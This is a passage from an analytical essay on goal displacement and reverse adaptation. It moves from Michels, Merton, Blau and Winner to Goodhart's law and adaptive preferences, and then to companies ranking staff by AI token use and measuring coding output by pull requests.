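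Drift better explains what happened outside the companies. Political parties wrote angrier posts for their own reasons, without being told to by Facebook. The users of X who came to follow activists one account at a time did not set out to change their politics. These effects arose as many people adapted to a formula, and the company could not have reversed all of them by restoring the old formula. Drift explains the harms to teenagers less well, because they arise from heavy use, which the platforms measured and tried to increase.

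Piccardi and colleagues found no significant loss of engagement when they moved hostile posts down the feed, which complicates both explanations. If that result held for a whole platform, a company could reduce hostility at almost no cost, and profit would not explain a failure to do so. However, their estimates are too rough to be sure. Users who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46 percent of the posts they saw, against 0.74 percent in the comparison group. That gap could be due to chance, but a company that depends on engagement would want to know before making the change.

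## Goal displacement in bureaucracies

The founders of an office or a party adopt some means of serving its purpose, such as a set of rules, a count of work done or a permanent staff. Years later, their successors often treat the means as the purpose. Sociologists call this goal displacement. It closely resembles Winner's reverse adaptation, and scholars have studied it for longer. Most of the classic cases involve very little machinery, so they help to show how far the process depends on technology.

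### A party and its officials

The German-born sociologist Robert Michels gave an early account of goal displacement in *Political Parties* (1911), drawing mainly on the Social Democratic Party of Germany. He had been an active member from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). The party's founders wanted to replace capitalism and intended the members to run the party. Michels asked how paid officials had come to control it.

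The passages reprinted as Michels's *Oligarchy* begin with the claim that isolated workers are defenseless and can resist employers only by organizing. But ten thousand members can't meet to debate every decision, so they choose delegates. At first the members keep these delegates under close control. Italian farm workers, for example, would not let their representative open talks with employers until every member had signed a written authorization. As the work gets harder, delegates need to know the law and speak well, and the movement begins to train them. Of 141 students Michels counted at the party's school in Berlin, 101 already held posts in the labor movement or obtained one as soon as the course ended. The other 40 went back to manual labor.

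Eventually the members can't follow what their officials do and have to make do with summary reports. Michels concluded that every organization tends toward oligarchy, or rule by a few. Goal displacement goes further than oligarchy because the organization itself becomes the goal. Socialists reasoned that organization was the only way to reach socialism, so the party's revolutionary content must lie in the organization itself. They would sooner give up democracy than let it get in the organization's way. Michels also argued that a party with a large staff, treasury and press has much to lose by provoking the state, so it grows cautious about revolution.

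Tolbert and Hiatt write that Michels became disenchanted with leaders whom he saw as cynically building an undemocratic machine while promising equality. But his book mostly argues that the gulf between leaders and members widens for technical reasons, without anyone wishing it. A cynical leader never held the original goal, so he has not lost it. Displacement better describes people who sincerely believe they still serve that goal.

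Later evidence gave Michels mixed support. In August 1914 the party's deputies voted for the government's war credits, which many readers took as confirmation. Fear for the organization was one motive, but many Social Democrats also believed that Germany was defending itself against Russia. *Union Democracy* (Lipset, Trow and Coleman, 1956) described an American printers' union in which two parties competed for office and members regularly voted their leaders out. Jacobin accepts that large parties at least tend to fall under the control of professional functionaries. That seems about right, but it is much weaker than Michels's famous "iron law".

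### How rules become values

Merton explained how displacement can happen in the mind of a single official. In 1938, in *Social Structure and Anomie*, he had described groups in which activities that began as means turn into ends in themselves. Two years later he applied the idea to bureaucracy. The German sociologist Max Weber had stressed what bureaucracies achieve when trained officials apply general rules: precision, reliability and efficiency. Merton asked what the same arrangement prevents. His argument, which he reprinted with additions in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), runs roughly as follows:

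1. A bureaucracy works only if its officials behave predictably, so they must keep to the rules.
2. Commands alone do not secure this. Officials also have to feel strongly about doing their duty and staying within their authority.
3. These feelings are often stronger than the work requires. Merton compared the excess to the margin of safety that an engineer allows in the supports of a bridge.
4. Officials transfer the feelings from the purpose of the rules to the rules themselves, and come to see obedience as good in its own right.
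5. A case then arises that the authors of the rules did not foresee. The official applies the rule anyway and defeats its purpose.

An official's usual career encourages this, because promotion by seniority, regular raises and a pension all reward caution. Officials who expect to work together for life also defend one another and take pride in their routines. Merton thought this pride was perhaps a more important reason for their resistance to change than self-interest.

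His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen. Citizenship required five years of continuous residence, and the naturalization bureau ruled that he had interrupted his by going to Antarctica, although he had sailed on a ship under the American flag and stayed at the expedition's base, Little America.

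The case is less clear than Merton makes it look. The bureau explained that it could not treat the base as American soil without intruding on international questions outside its authority, and officials have some reason to respect such limits. Merton also notes that rules protect subordinates from arbitrary superiors. To establish displacement, one would have to show that keeping the rule harmed its purpose more than an exception would have. We also can't tell from one anecdote how often this happens. The French sociologist Crozier complained that even after fifty years of work by first-rate scholars, discussion of bureaucracy was still largely a domain of myths.

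Peter Blau, a student of Merton's who spent months observing two government offices, disputed the fourth step. He found that officials who felt secure often adapted the rules sensibly, while those who clung to them tended to be anxious about their standing with superiors and colleagues. Merton counted secure careers among the causes of rigidity, but on Blau's account a manager could reduce it by making officials feel safer.

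### Lost goals and finished goals

An organization's leaders can also bargain its goals away. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the US Congress created in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and develop a poor region. The TVA's leaders promised to work through local institutions instead of ruling from Washington. They handed much of the farm program to the state agricultural colleges and their extension services, which had close ties to the Farm Bureau, an organization dominated by better-off farmers.

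This won the Authority powerful local allies, who expected something in return. The Authority's agricultural staff sided with them against other federal agencies, including one that helped poor farmers. The Authority also retreated from a policy of keeping broad strips of land around its reservoirs in public ownership. Selznick called the process cooptation, meaning that an organization brings outsiders who might threaten it into its decision-making. Unlike Merton's clerk, who is too devoted to the rules, Selznick's administrators changed course because they needed allies. They could reply that the Authority did build its dams and power stations, and might not have done so without those allies.

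A different case is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the American charity behind the March of Dimes, which David Sills (1957) studied in *The Volunteers*. The foundation raised money for polio patients and research, including the work that led to Jonas Salk's vaccine. In 1955 a large trial showed the vaccine worked. The foundation had nearly finished its job, but it still had local chapters across the country and many volunteers who were good at raising money. Sills thought the foundation was well placed to take on something new. In 1958 it announced that it would turn to other conditions, including birth defects.

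Sociologists call this goal succession, in which an organization reaches its goal and replaces it with another, whereas in goal displacement people stop pursuing a goal they have not reached. The foundation did not neglect polio, but one might still ask who chose the new goal, and whether it was the most urgent use of the money or the one that best suited an existing network of fundraisers. The same questions apply to one of Winner's five patterns of reverse adaptation, in which a system looks for a new mission after completing its old one.

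### Measures that become targets

Blau's best-known case, from *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), is a state employment agency whose staff interviewed unemployed people and tried to find them jobs. At first, supervisors judged the interviewers mainly by how many interviews they held. Interviewers therefore had good reason to hurry rather than spend an afternoon looking for a job for someone hard to place.

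Such a count can badly mislead. Suppose two interviewers each work 40 hours, and one gives each client half an hour while the other gives each an hour.

| | Short interviews | Long interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews held | 80 | 40 |
| People placed in jobs | 8 | 12 |
| People placed per 100 interviews | 10 | 30 |

The faster worker conducts twice as many interviews, but the slower one finds jobs for 50% more people. If a supervisor persuades the slower worker to copy the faster one, the office will conduct 40 more interviews while four fewer people find work. This can happen even if everyone in the office still cares about the unemployed. Unlike Merton's mechanism, it requires no special attachment to the rules, only a supervisor who relies on the interview count and staff who want a good report.

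One remedy is to count placements. The agency began to record them, along with referrals and several other figures, and Blau thought this improved its work. But the new records also led interviewers to compete for job openings, and some hid notices of vacancies from their colleagues. A placement rate would tempt interviewers to see only clients who were easy to place. An interviewer who placed nine of ten such clients would have a rate of 90 per 100, the best in the office, but would still place fewer people than the slow worker in the table.

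These are examples of Goodhart's law, which applies to offices as much as to social media feeds. In 1975, writing about monetary policy, the Bank of England economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later reworded the law to cover any measure that becomes a target.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim at about the same time. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more others will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a school program in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' test results. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to test questions.

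Goodhart's law concerns what a manager can learn from a number, while Campbell's law also covers damage to the work and so to the people it serves, such as pupils or job seekers. Facebook's 2018 change illustrates both, because comments became worse evidence of meaningful conversation and political parties changed what they wrote to attract them. Neither law holds everywhere, since a count can remain useful when little depends on it or when the easiest way to raise it is to do the job well.

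### Winner's debt and what he added

Winner relied chiefly on Ellul and Galbraith for his account of reverse adaptation, and didn't present it as a development of this research. In his notes he doesn't cite Merton's essay on bureaucracy, Selznick or Sills. He cites Michels, but in a list of writers on ruling elites. He cites Blau's later book with W. Richard Scott as evidence that many organizations are less centralized than Weber's model suggests.

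The most likely link between goal displacement and reverse adaptation is Merton's foreword to the English translation of Ellul's *The Technological Society*, the edition that Winner used. Merton wrote that technique turns ends into means and means into ends, so that "know-how" acquires an ultimate value. Mars Hill Audio, which produces interviews on religion and culture, introduces an excerpt from Winner with this passage, and the resemblance is plain. Winner had very probably read the foreword, but he doesn't cite it in his notes. Both men also drew on the economist Thorstein Veblen. Merton borrowed Veblen's phrase "trained incapacity" for skills that become blind spots when conditions change, and Winner used Veblen's account of how machine work shapes people's habits of thought. The connection between the two ideas is therefore mainly a later reading, though a reasonable one.

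Winner gave equipment much more weight than Merton did. In 1957 Merton pointed out that a physicist doesn't ordinarily own a cyclotron and must join an organization that has one, but he was explaining why so many people become employees. Equipment plays no part in his account of how rules become values. In Winner's account, a technical system's size, complexity and cost put its original purpose at risk. An employment agency can start counting something else next month, whereas Galbraith's large corporation has invested too much in its plans to leave customers' wants or government rules to chance.

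He also extended the idea of goal displacement to society as a whole. Balchen still wanted to be a citizen, and the agency's clients still wanted jobs, so they could tell that the officials were failing them. People whose own wants have changed to suit a system have no such complaint. Someone who wants a car because the shops are now miles away may be satisfied with it. This makes reverse adaptation more serious than a badly run office but also harder to prove, because customers would also be satisfied if the system were serving them well.

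The older cases suggest that expensive equipment is not a necessary cause of goal displacement. The Tennessee Valley Authority owned enormous dams, yet Selznick traced the change in its farm policy to a political bargain. The polio foundation owned nothing comparable and still persuaded the public to give to a new cause. Winner could answer that he counts organizations as technology too, but then equipment would no longer distinguish his explanation from those of Michels and Merton. A more defensible claim is that expensive equipment makes displacement more likely and harder to reverse, because the people in charge have more to lose by returning to the original goal.

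## Reverse adaptation: fitting ends to the available means

Winner defined reverse adaptation as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". He saw it in individuals, whose wants and standards shift as they live with technology, and in large systems, whose managers try to shape the markets, laws and wants that ought to direct those systems.

People ordinarily think of using a tool as choosing an end and then finding the means. In reverse adaptation, they adjust their ends to fit the means they already have. A car owner, for example, starts to prefer the friends, shops and jobs that are easy to reach by road. Winner thought that choosing the end first was the exception in practice. He argued that people misunderstand what happens to them because they still expect technology to follow that order, though he did not argue that every departure from it was bad.

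### How a person's ends change

People want a power station to be efficient, producing the most output for a given input. Winner complained that they also apply this standard to leisure, learning and conversation. He mocked the fashion for speed-reading courses, which promised more words per minute and better comprehension. Nietzsche had advised readers to take a walk and ponder what they found insightful in a book, which does not increase reading speed.

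Winner gave two reasons why such standards spread. One is habit. People who have to be quick and accurate all day at work begin to judge everything else by speed and accuracy. He cited the psychologist Kenneth Keniston, who had studied alienated young people and described a "technological ego" that puts problem-solving and measurement ahead of play and fantasy. The other reason is that institutions tend to arrange decisions so that only arguments about means have any effect. A committee can easily compare the cost of two machines but will struggle to reopen the question of what they are for.

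These examples illustrate reverse adaptation more than they provide evidence for it. People may take a speed-reading course to get through a lot of dull reports and still read novels slowly.

General wants also become wants for particular products. The wish to get around narrows into a wish for a car, and the need to eat becomes a need for a refrigerator, a stove and a convenient supermarket. Anyone who wants the product then has a reason to want everything it depends on. Winner wrote that he voted for Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company, every time he switched on his electric typewriter. But "voted" is too strong, because a customer with only one supplier may use it and still wish for another.

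Winner's most careful example is the college entrance test. A machine-scored test measures only what a student can show by filling in squares with a pencil during a four-hour examination. Students and teachers learn what earns points, and Winner reported that many American high-school seniors spent most of their time practicing for the test. By the 1970s people worried that elementary writing skills were declining because multiple-choice tests didn't measure them. An official of the testing organization said teachers had warned that schools would not value writing, or require it, unless the College Board tested it.

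Winner goes a step further than Goodhart's law by claiming that people come to value whatever the test can measure. His evidence doesn't quite show this. A student who drills for the test wants to get into college, as students did before. The teachers who gave the warning had changed what they did, or feared they would have to, but they evidently still cared about writing. Reverse adaptation would be complete only when teachers no longer thought that a student who couldn't write had missed anything.

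### Five patterns in large systems

Winner described five patterns that reverse adaptation can take in a large system. He didn't claim that they were universal.

- Controlling markets. In theory, customers decide what a company makes by buying it or not. Galbraith, whom Winner followed here, used firms such as General Motors and U.S. Steel to show how companies escape this. They buy up their suppliers and sales outlets, grow large enough to dictate terms to smaller firms, or sign long contracts that fix prices and amounts in advance.
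- Controlling regulators. Companies and public agencies influence the laws and officials that govern them. Winner remarked that nobody was surprised to find Standard Oil spending millions to fight laws against pollution.
- Seeking a new mission. After landing men on the Moon, the American space agency NASA proposed a space shuttle, expeditions to Mars and Venus, colonies in space and a new kind of short-haul aircraft. Winner thought the underlying argument was always that the country should not let such a fine team break up.
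- Creating the needs served. Companies use advertising and product design to make people want what they are ready to produce, such as automatic garage door openers. Winner did not call these wants false, because people really have them. He called them "not autonomous", because a company that needed the demand had done much to produce it.
- Finding a crisis that justifies growth. If Congress lost interest in new weapons, Winner wrote, the Department of Defense could produce fresh intelligence of a "gap" in exactly that area. He was careful to say that this need not involve lying. An organization that holds most of the information can publicize it selectively, and outsiders seldom know enough to ask about alternatives.

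Organizations can also combine these patterns. Winner's example was the power companies of the 1970s, which warned of an energy crisis while spending millions to advertise luxury appliances that used a lot of electricity. He called such cases "double reverse adaptations", because the companies encouraged demand and then used the resulting shortage to argue for expansion.

Some of this could have a more innocent explanation. The companies may honestly have feared a shortage, like the planners in Collingridge's hedging circle. A company might also advertise electric heating to sell power that would otherwise go to waste in winter, while worrying that air conditioning would cause a shortage in summer. Ruling this out would require knowing which appliances the companies promoted and when they expected to run short.

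Two of the patterns also fit Winner's definition badly because they leave people's ends unchanged. When Standard Oil defeats a pollution law, the people who wanted clean air still want it, and when a manufacturer dictates terms to a small supplier, the supplier still has the same aims. These companies are using ordinary power to stop others from enforcing their own ends. Ends do change when an agency persuades the public to adopt a new mission, when advertising creates a want, or when a crisis makes expansion look necessary.

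### Why systems might come to control ends

Behind the patterns lies a general argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A large system with many interdependent parts needs to be certain of its supplies, its customers and the rules it works under.
2. People who can set ends for the system independently, and change them, are a source of uncertainty.
3. The people who run such systems therefore bring those ends under their own control.

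Large systems need to plan, as Galbraith had argued of the large corporation. Winner thought that without planning many enterprises would fail, and that breakdowns would spread from one system to another. He also noticed how readily people treat any limit on planning as a step back toward the Stone Age, as if technology could move only forward or backward. But a company can also deal with uncertainty in other ways, such as holding stocks, taking out insurance, making several products or building in small units, as Collingridge recommended. The need for control is greatest where equipment is expensive, slow to build and useless for anything else, and not every large system depends on such equipment.

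Independent ends don't always create uncertainty. People have long wanted light after dark, and a power company can count on this without persuading anybody. Uncertainty comes from ends that people can change quickly and have the power to enforce. An outside end can even protect an organization. In 1961 President Kennedy set NASA the goal of landing a man on the Moon, and the agency grew greatly as a result. Its future became uncertain once it had reached that goal and nobody gave it another as large.

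Winner's argument is weakest where it moves from a system needing control to the system getting it. He writes of systems that "decide" and "seek", and a critic could object that systems cannot do either. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, describes a related argument by the social theorist Jon Elster. Biologists may explain an organ by its benefits because natural selection links the two, but social scientists have no equally general mechanism for institutions. Winner could answer that by "system" he meant people and equipment together. He would then need to identify, for each example, the particular managers, lobbyists or advertisers who tried to change an end, and explain why they succeeded.

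Large organizations often fail when they try to fit ends to their means. Winner's list of projects in search of a purpose includes the SST, Boeing's supersonic airliner. Boeing and the city of Seattle badly wanted the work, but Congress cut off funding in 1971. General Motors, one of Galbraith's examples of control over the market, went bankrupt in 2009 after losing customers to rivals for decades. Large organizations also obstruct one another, as when a gas company and an electricity company both want to heat the same house.

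The argument therefore supports a tendency rather than a rule, and Winner's own conclusion was about as modest. He granted that markets also influence technology, as the economist Jacob Schmookler had shown in his work on invention. He hypothesized that as large systems spread, reverse adaptation would become an increasingly important way of deciding what gets done. Testing whether its importance grew would require comparing different periods, which he did not do.

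### Learning what to want

The American philosopher John Dewey gives a good reason to doubt that fitting ends to means is a fault. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he argued that ends arise in the course of acting. People threw things and shot before they had targets, and they set up targets only after they noticed what they hit and liked some of the results. Similarly, many people must have dreamed of light without the trouble of oil and lamps, but this remained a wish until Edison's study of how electricity produces light made it an aim.

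Means can also give people a reason to drop an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* describes a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log that would bridge it is narrow, and she has poor balance, so she decides the lake isn't so attractive after all. She has adjusted her end to match the available means, and she would have been foolish not to. On Dewey's view, people can't judge an end's worth without knowing what it takes to reach it.

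Winner's definition covers this sensible walker as well as the manipulated consumer, so we can't use it alone to decide when to worry. He saw part of this difficulty: he accepted that human needs have always depended on what a society has available, but replied that deliberate stimulation of needs was now much greater than in any earlier period. That may well be true, but it doesn't show which of the new needs people would be better off without.

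Dewey offered part of an answer by imagining people who for generations had been shown targets they had no part in making, handed bows, and constantly pressed to keep shooting. Eventually someone would conclude that targets existed to make people active. Dewey's *Aims in Education*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), adds that the aims of people in this position serve the ends of others. It argues that a good aim instead grows out of what people are already doing, and that they can correct it as they see the results. Dewey complained that teachers received their aims from superior authorities and imposed them on children. The teachers Winner described sixty years later had much the same relation to the College Board.

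This helps with schools and offices, where somebody gives orders, but less with cars and supermarkets. Nobody orders people to want those, and people experience the desire as their own.

### Sour grapes

Elster (1982) worked on this problem in *Sour Grapes*, named after Aesop's fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called such preferences adaptive, meaning that people unconsciously adjust what they want to what they can get. He asked why anyone should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if those wants result from a lack of options.

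Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from several things that resemble them. A person who deliberately trains herself to want less, as the Stoics advised, knows what she is doing, while the fox doesn't. Someone who learns from experience may also change her mind, but she will not change it back merely because her old situation returns. Elster borrowed an example from the economist Amartya Sen, of a farm laborer who is reluctant to move to the city but might come to like it. If the laborer has learned something about city life, he should still prefer it after going home, but if he has only grown used to it, he will probably grow used to the country again. This test isn't perfect, because an addict's preference can also persist.

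Elster also distinguished adaptation from manipulation by others, and Winner's examples include both. A woman who comes to love driving after the local shops close has adapted, while a man who wants a garage door opener because of a clever advertisement has been manipulated. Elster warned against inferring one from the other. Rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but the subjects may have become content because frustration is painful, without the rulers having arranged it. Similarly, a car company's gains from people's love of driving don't show that the company produced it.

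Elster tentatively proposed a formal condition for preferences that are a person's own. If a change in the available options turns one set of preferences, P₁, into another, P₂, the person should not prefer x to y under P₁ but y to x under P₂, for any options x and y. Suppose a city resident prefers the tram to the car, and the city then closes the tramway. She satisfies the condition if she becomes indifferent between them, since she no longer needs to make fine distinctions about something she can't have, but she violates it if she comes to prefer the car.

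The condition applies to the fox, but it could also apply to people who have learned something. Once she was forced to drive, the resident may have discovered that she had been wrong about cars. To tell the difference, we would have to know why she changed her mind, or bring the tram back and see what she did.

Some philosophers think Elster judged adaptation too harshly. Tore Sandven, in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999), disputes Elster's claim that adaptation is incompatible with autonomy and rationality. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences that others dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Someone who has come to enjoy a quiet life in a small town may have no reason to regret it merely because she once lacked the money to leave.

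### A test for changed ends

A reasonable test is whether people would endorse the new end if they could still use the old means and knew how the change happened.

The first half of the test draws on Elster's point about freedom. If someone wants to do something and knows she is free not to do it, necessity can't have shaped her want. Other influences still could have. Advertising, for example, usually leaves people free to refuse, so the test also covers what they know.

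Knowledge matters, according to Colburn's *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011), because some influences are covert, meaning that they can explain what a person wants only if they stay hidden from that person. The fox can't go on calling the grapes sour once he realizes he thinks so only because they are out of reach. Colburn borrows another example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a woman buys a brand of cosmetics because advertisements have linked it to her unconscious desire for adventure. An advertisement that openly told adventurous people to use that brand would be laughable. If she learned how the advertisements had influenced her, she might still want the cosmetics, but she would need another reason.

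Electric light passes the test easily. Oil lamps are still sold and the history is well known, yet hardly anyone wants to go back. Speed reading passes for anyone who can read slowly but prefers to read fast. The car is a mixed case. Many people would keep theirs even if trams ran past the door, but some want a car mostly to get groceries and would give it up if they could once again walk to a shop.

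The car also shows that the test can be hard to apply. The old means was a tram with shops and jobs nearby, and no one can restore all of that for a single household as an experiment. The best available evidence comes from people who have lived with both arrangements, or from places that bring an old one back. Elster thought that the preferences of people who know both sides deserve more weight. He added, however, that people who spent every second year in the countryside in order to choose better would end up with more information but less character.

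A deeper problem is that the standards by which people endorse an end may themselves have changed. Colburn discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who was brought up to be obedient and disapproves of her own wish not to wash the dishes. If asked, she would endorse obedience. Similarly, a person who has learned to value speed above everything will approve of whatever is faster. Dewey accepted that every judgment must rest on something a person already values, but he thought she could examine that value too on another occasion. So a person's endorsement of an end is evidence that the end is her own, and it is better evidence if she still endorses the end after questioning the standard behind it.

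The test can also separate the two halves of a double reverse adaptation. A family that knew about the power company's advertising might still want its air conditioner, especially in a hot summer. But the family might be much less willing to pay for a new power station if it learned that the company warning of a shortage had spent millions encouraging people to use more electricity.

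## How organizations change their goals to suit generative AI

An organization can adopt generative AI and keep all its goals. Suppose a public library installs a chatbot to answer readers' questions. If the librarians still judge the service by whether readers find what they need, only the method has changed. If they start judging it by the number of chats, a proxy measure has replaced the goal. And if the library decides that its job is to answer the kinds of question a chatbot handles well, and closes the desk that helped people search the town archives, it has changed its goal to suit the chatbot.

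Only the proxy and the restated goal count as reverse adaptation. Even these may be harmless or wise, since people sometimes have good reasons to drop an aim. It also matters how the librarians use their numbers, since they can count chats to plan staffing without treating a busy month as a success.

### Ranking staff by tokens

Language models process text in units called tokens, each about three-quarters of a word, and companies often pay for AI by the token. By early 2026 several large technology companies were comparing employees by how many tokens they used. People called the resulting competition "tokenmaxxing".

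An employee at Meta built a leaderboard named "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude. It covered more than 85,000 people and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". Meta's staff used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Gergely calculated in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that this would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, and perhaps more than $100 million even with a discount. Engineers at Meta told him that people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work, and that careless use of AI seemed to have caused some outages.

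Amazon's staff reportedly ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to raise their usage counts. Amazon had told them that the counts would not affect performance reviews, but several employees suspected that managers looked at them anyway (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). So a number can become a target without any formal reward if people believe that someone important is watching it.

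A Microsoft engineer told Gergely about asking AI questions that the documentation already answered, which took ten times as long as reading it, and about having AI build prototypes only to throw them away. The engineer was fairly new and worried about appearing to use too little AI. Blau's anxious officials had clung to their rules in much the same way. At Salesforce, a program on employees' computers showed their AI spending beside the minimum the company expected. Some developers looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average.

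These employees had changed their behavior, though not necessarily their values. The Microsoft engineer knew that the work was slower. This is an example of Goodhart's law, but not of complete reverse adaptation.

Some managers did seem to believe in the measure. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. But an excellent engineer may have more work worth handing to an AI, so a colleague who spent as much might not become as productive. The chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process tokens, said something must be wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 did not use $250,000 worth of tokens.

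A better defense of the rankings is that they can push developers who distrust AI to try the tools, and can identify heavy users who have something to teach the others. Conaway (2026) wrote *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* for DORA, a research program on software teams, which found that about 30 percent of developers trusted AI's output little or not at all. If a company wants its staff to experiment, the number of tokens they use is a rough measure of that for a few months. Conaway still thought that the harms outweighed the benefits, partly because some developers had reportedly begun to hide their best methods from colleagues. The interviewers in Blau's study had hidden job vacancies for much the same reason.

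One longtime engineer at Meta suspected that heavier AI use had been management's real goal, because records of engineers working with AI could help train Meta's next coding model. If so, the token count wasn't meant to measure productivity, and management didn't tell staff its purpose. But the engineer was guessing, and records of agents doing pointless work would probably make poor training data.

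Some employers have made using AI part of the job. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shopify, which makes software for online shops, called it "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. An employer can require a tool without changing its goal, as a hospital does when it requires doctors to keep electronic records. The goal has changed if an engineer who works just as well without AI still fails to meet the standard. Whether Coinbase went that far depends on how good the dismissed engineers' work was.

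Shopify's ranking of employees by token use turned out better than most. The company started it in 2025 and later renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Its head of engineering asked the heaviest users what they were building, and the company could cut off anyone's access when spending suddenly jumped. The cutoffs also exposed faults in its systems. Shopify used the token count as a reason to ask questions, so an employee who had wasted tokens would have had to explain why.

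### The end of the rankings

The fashion faded within months. Meta's leaderboard disappeared soon after the news site The Information reported on it in April. Amazon dropped its ranking too, and a senior vice-president told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*). Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) lists Meta and AT&T among the other companies that set limits.

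Few of these companies could point to gains that matched the cost. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) reported that spending had risen without a similar rise in productivity. In a Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 12,000 frontline employees, 42 percent said that regular use of AI saved them about a working day each week. But 66 percent had received little or no guidance on how to use the time they saved, and half said they weren't spending it on other strategic projects. The time savings are the employees' own estimates, so they are weak evidence of a gain. The lack of guidance, however, suggests that many employers pushed employees to use AI before deciding what it was for.

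Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) think in *TokenBudgeting* that the press exaggerated the episode. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that spoke with more than 50 corporate customers of AI companies. They blame the well-known cases on poor incentives and lax oversight, which they didn't find at other organizations. Most companies also spent far too little on AI to have the problem. Among customers of Ramp, a firm that handles business expenses, the median company spent $136 a year per employee on AI, compared with almost $90,000 for a company at the 99th percentile.

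SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of AI spending to investors, and it met some of these customers at an AI conference, which probably few skeptics attended. Its figures are still a good reason not to treat Meta as typical. They are also consistent with the engineers' accounts, because a practice that few companies adopt can still involve many people if those companies are very large.

The quick reversal counts against the idea that reverse adaptation, once started, keeps going by itself. The waste appeared on these companies' own bills, an advantage that Facebook's managers lacked when they weighed the harms of engagement ranking. A proxy measure is likely to last longer when the harm falls on people outside the organization.

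### From code written to software used

Scott Wu, who runs the AI coding company Cognition, advised companies to rank people by their output instead. But programming has many outputs, and AI affects some far more than others. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

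Developers save their work in small batches called commits. They then submit a pull request, which asks colleagues to review a set of changes before adding it to the main program. A release is a numbered version packaged for use. The estimated effects of adopting all the AI tools shrink at each stage:

| Output | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
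| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. The comparison is slightly unfair because the commit figure includes agents that work unsupervised. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate these agents' effect on releases, since the agents can't release software directly. Without them, commits rose by about 140 percent, still far more than releases.

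Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that remains, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model has a single stage, with AI's contribution A and human effort H given equal weight:

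output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, which equals 1/(1 + 3). If A and H both start at 1, doubling A raises output by 21 percent, but even an unlimited supply of A raises it by only 26 percent, because people still have to do their part. The equal weights are only an illustration, and the limit would change if AI took over more of the human work.

The researchers also found that four large app marketplaces had been getting more new apps since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The data do not cover software that companies write for their own use, where the results could differ.

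A manager can therefore report that AI has nearly tripled output if she counts commits, raised it by a third if she counts releases, or left it unchanged if she counts users. A company that has spent heavily on AI has a reason to prefer the measure that rose most, though these differences are not evidence that any company has changed its goal.

He and colleagues studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineering productivity within twelve months, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. (A merged pull request is a code change that has become part of the main program.) The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per engineer barely changed when the goal was announced. It rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, kept rising with experience,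 and was close to double in the tenth month.

He and colleagues checked whether developers were padding their numbers, for example by splitting one change into several, as Goodhart's law would predict. They found that the added pull requests were larger than before and included proportionally more new features and bug fixes. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain, and the share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat. Developers chose when to adopt AI, so the exact size of its effect remains uncertain, but the number of pull requests seems to have remained a much more reliable measure than token counts. One likely reason is that a pull request normally needs somebody else's approval, whereas anyone can use tokens alone.

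That safeguard weakened as the volume grew. The number of requests per reviewer doubled. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. If the only purpose of review is to catch faults, the company lost little by changing its method, judging by the flat rate of reversals. But reviewers also learn how their colleagues' code works. The company's measure could not show whether that knowledge, or the skill of reviewing, was being lost, and nothing suggests that anyone decided to give them up. In that respect the case looks more like drift than a change of goal.

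### Do AI tools narrow the questions scientists ask?

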